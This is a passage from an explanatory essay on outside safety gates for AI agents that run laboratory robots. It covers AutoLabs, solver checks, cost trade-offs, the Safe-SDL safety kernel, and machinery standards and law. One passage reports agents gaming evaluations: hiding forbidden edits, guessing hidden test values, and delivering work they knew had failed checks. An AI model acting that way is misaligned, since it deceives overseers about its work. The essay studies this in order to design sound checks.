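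The team tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments. With self-checks and a model trained to reason step by step, AutoLabs came close to matching protocols written by experts, even for a difficult synthesis on several plates. The reasoning model, rather than the self-checks, brought the biggest improvement, cutting errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that guided checks improved the procedure, while unguided checks were better at catching wrong amounts but sometimes inserted unnecessary steps that added water.

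AutoLabs is weak evidence that self-checks are enough, because it doesn't rely on them alone. Its prompt contains the robot's limits, but Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that stating them there "does not guarantee compliance". Ordinary code therefore translates the protocol into the robot's file format, and a person reviews the result before anything runs.

Human checkers also miss errors. An expert engineer improved the results a lot but still overlooked some errors, including a missing stirring speed, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment. A fixed rule could easily catch some of these, such as the missing stirring speed. Non-experts who answered the system's questions got worse protocols than the system produced without them, so a laboratory that relies on a human in the loop should consider that person's expertise.

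### What a gate adds to a solver the agent already has

The best objection to a separate gate is that the agent can call the solver itself. Agents already do this, and the better designs in Hephaestus-CCX came from repeated rounds of feedback from a solver's report. If a gate then runs the same solver on the same file, the result adds no new information about the physics.

The value of a check depends on who supplies its inputs. The steel bracket from the first section is 5 mm thick and carries a load of 100 N. If the agent types 10 N by mistake, its solver correctly returns a stress of 24 MPa and a safety factor of 10.4 for that load, and the agent reports success. A gate that applies the same formula to the load in the client's brief gets 240 MPa and a factor of 1.04, and rejects the bracket. Such input errors happen in practice, as with the agent that simulated a bar under tension with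 a pulling force of zero. If the mistake is in the brief, though, both checks will pass the bracket.

A gate also prevents an agent from delivering work that fails the check. In the Modelica study, some agents reported that their error was too large but delivered the work anyway. Another solver would not have helped these agents, because they had already done the calculation and needed a gate that would reject their work.

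A separate checker matters even more if an agent tries to influence its score. Cole and colleagues found attempts to earn points without doing the intended work in 38 of their 2,912 trials (1.3%). One agent edited the program that collected its changes to hide forbidden ones. Another tried to guess the random numbers behind the hidden cases. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately with its own clean copy of the checking code. If the agent had run the official test on its own computer, some of these attempts might have worked.

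Finally, a gate can use test cases the agent hasn't seen. This advantage shrinks with use, because the agent learns something about the hidden cases from every rejection. It learns a lot from a detailed one, which helps it make repairs but weakens the next test. The usual solution in machine learning is to keep two sets of cases, one for feedback and one for the final decision. For the bracket, the agent could get full reports on a load at the tip, while the gate tests a sideways load only at the end.

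So the agent should have free use of the solver, but the gate should repeat the decisive calculation with loads, limits and test cases from a source other than the agent.

### What a gate costs

A gate is worth its running costs if this holds for the average proposal:

share of bad proposals × share of those it catches × cost of carrying one out > share of good proposals × share of those it blocks × cost of a needless block + cost of the check.

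Suppose a gate catches 80% of bad proposals and blocks 4% of good ones. Each needless block wastes $50 of time, and each check costs $1. The table gives the damage a bad proposal has to do, on average, for the gate to break even:

| Share of proposals that are bad | Break-even damage |
|---|---|
| 10% | $35 |
| 1% | $373 |
| 0.1% | $3,750 |
| 0.01% | $37,500 |

An outside checker that protects only cheap glassware is worth using if one in ten of the agent's proposals is bad. If only one in ten thousand is bad, a checker is worth using only where a mistake could wreck an expensive instrument or hurt somebody. Some checkers are therefore already not worth using, and more will join them each year as models improve.

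This argument is weaker against very cheap checks. Suppose a fixed limit costs nothing to run and catches only 30% of bad proposals, but blocks one good proposal in a thousand. If only 0.01% of proposals are bad, the limit breaks even at about $1,700.

Maintaining a simulator is an additional cost. If it takes $5,000 of staff time a year, it adds 50 cents per proposal when the simulator checks 10,000 proposals a year, and $50 when it checks 100. A busy laboratory that repeats similar work can therefore afford a much better gate than a research group that rebuilds its equipment every month. But the research group may need the gate more, because its old limits go out of date faster.

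Blocking work can also waste more than staff time. QuEra's agent lost whole nights waiting for permission, and a gate that stops a reaction halfway may ruin the sample. But the calculation also treats harm to people as a sum of money, which few laboratories would accept.

### Hazards that no physics check sees

False confidence is harder to measure. Passing a check can discourage people from looking for problems the check doesn't cover. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for the safe design of automated laboratories, describes a case in which an AI-directed synthesis made the intended product along with an unexpected by-product. The laboratory identified products by mass, and the two molecules had the same mass, so the system treated the step as successful. It continued and ended up with a complex mixture.

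Every command in that run could have been within the temperature, pressure and movement limits, and a better simulator of the robot would not have helped. The laboratory solved the problem by adding nuclear magnetic resonance, a second measurement that can distinguish molecules of equal mass by their structure. The foam in Genentech's protein assay also needed a diagnosis rather than a stricter limit.

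Other hazards depend on what people want. A physics check cannot detect that a chemist meant a different solvent, that the experiment has no control sample or that the product is a poison that someone intends to use. Someone who understands the purpose of the work needs to review it for these problems, even if it passes the physics check.

### Safety built into the architecture

*Safe-SDL* makes the strongest claim for separate checks. It argues that safety mechanisms in a laboratory's architecture are "essential rather than optional" because a language model can write a command that is valid code but chemically dangerous, a problem it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

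In its design, a small program called the safety kernel stands between the AI planner and the equipment. A command goes through these steps:

1. The planner submits the change it wants.
2. The kernel reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. A digital twin simulates the whole change, including the states in between.
4. The kernel tests the simulated states against the laboratory's limits.
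5. If they pass, the equipment carries out the command, and sensors watch for departures from the prediction.
6. The kernel confirms that the result matches the request.

A barrier function, like the one that slowed the robot near the wall, also filters the commands to the motors and heaters.

In the paper's main example, the planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The kernel rejects the command because the simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C. The planner then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and this passes. A fixed limit on the heater would not have caught the danger, since the heat comes from the reaction. But the simulation can predict the spike only if somebody knows how much heat the reaction releases. According to the paper, new reactions need cautious assumptions until someone has measured that heat.

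The paper's evidence for "essential" is weaker than its design. It relies heavily on poor LabSafety Bench scores, which show that the older models tested needed protection, but not that this architecture provides it or that later models will need as much. The paper also lists useful measures, such as how often a gate blocks safe operations, but leaves laboratories to collect them.

The paper also gives a better reason for using an outside checker, which does not depend on any model's score. Engineers can partly verify a small kernel, as they can the backup controller that takes over from an agent, but they cannot do this for a large language model. The paper goes too far when it says that no single failure can cause physical harm without getting past several independent layers, because the twin, the kernel and the barrier function may all rely on the same faulty thermometer.

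### What machine-safety rules already require

Machines had safety standards before AI agents began to control them. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot itself. It sets requirements for inherently safe design, for measures that reduce the remaining risk and for the information users receive. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine, which makes sense because the same arm poses very different hazards with a soft gripper than with a blade. The second part covers the complete installation.

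The 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, it clarifies the requirements for functional safety, which set how reliably functions such as a protective stop must work. It also divides robots into two classes for functional safety and adds requirements on cybersecurity and on robots that work alongside people. *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety* describes the functional-safety requirements as now explicit, whereas the old edition only implied them. The standard does not apply to medical robots, service robots in public places or household products, so it does not cover a kitchen robot that takes orders from a language model.

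In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) also sets legal health and safety requirements for machines and their safety components, and is due to apply from January 2027. The definition of a safety component includes software. To qualify, a component must serve a safety function and be sold separately, its failure must put people in danger, and the machine must be able to run without it. A gate sold as a program that keeps a robot arm away from people could well meet this definition, which would give its maker legal duties, but a program that checks whether a protocol makes scientific sense probably would not.

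The regulation sets stricter rules for some learned checkers. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that an independent body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety. A filter that keeps learning while it protects a worker would seem to belong in this category. Because a fixed speed limit does not, manufacturers have another reason to prefer simple checks where they are good enough.

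Connecting an agent to a machine already in use can also have legal consequences. Under the regulation, a physical or digital change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it requires certain new protection. That protection can be a guard that requires changes to the existing safety controls, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Suppose a factory arm has repeated one path for years, and its owner lets an agent choose new paths. If the arm can now reach a walkway and needs a light curtain wired into its safety controls, the change would probably count as a substantial modification.

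The law may not cover many of the laboratories in this field, because it exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A home-built ion trap might be exempt. A standard robot arm from a catalogue was not specially designed for research, so using it in a laboratory does not obviously exempt it.
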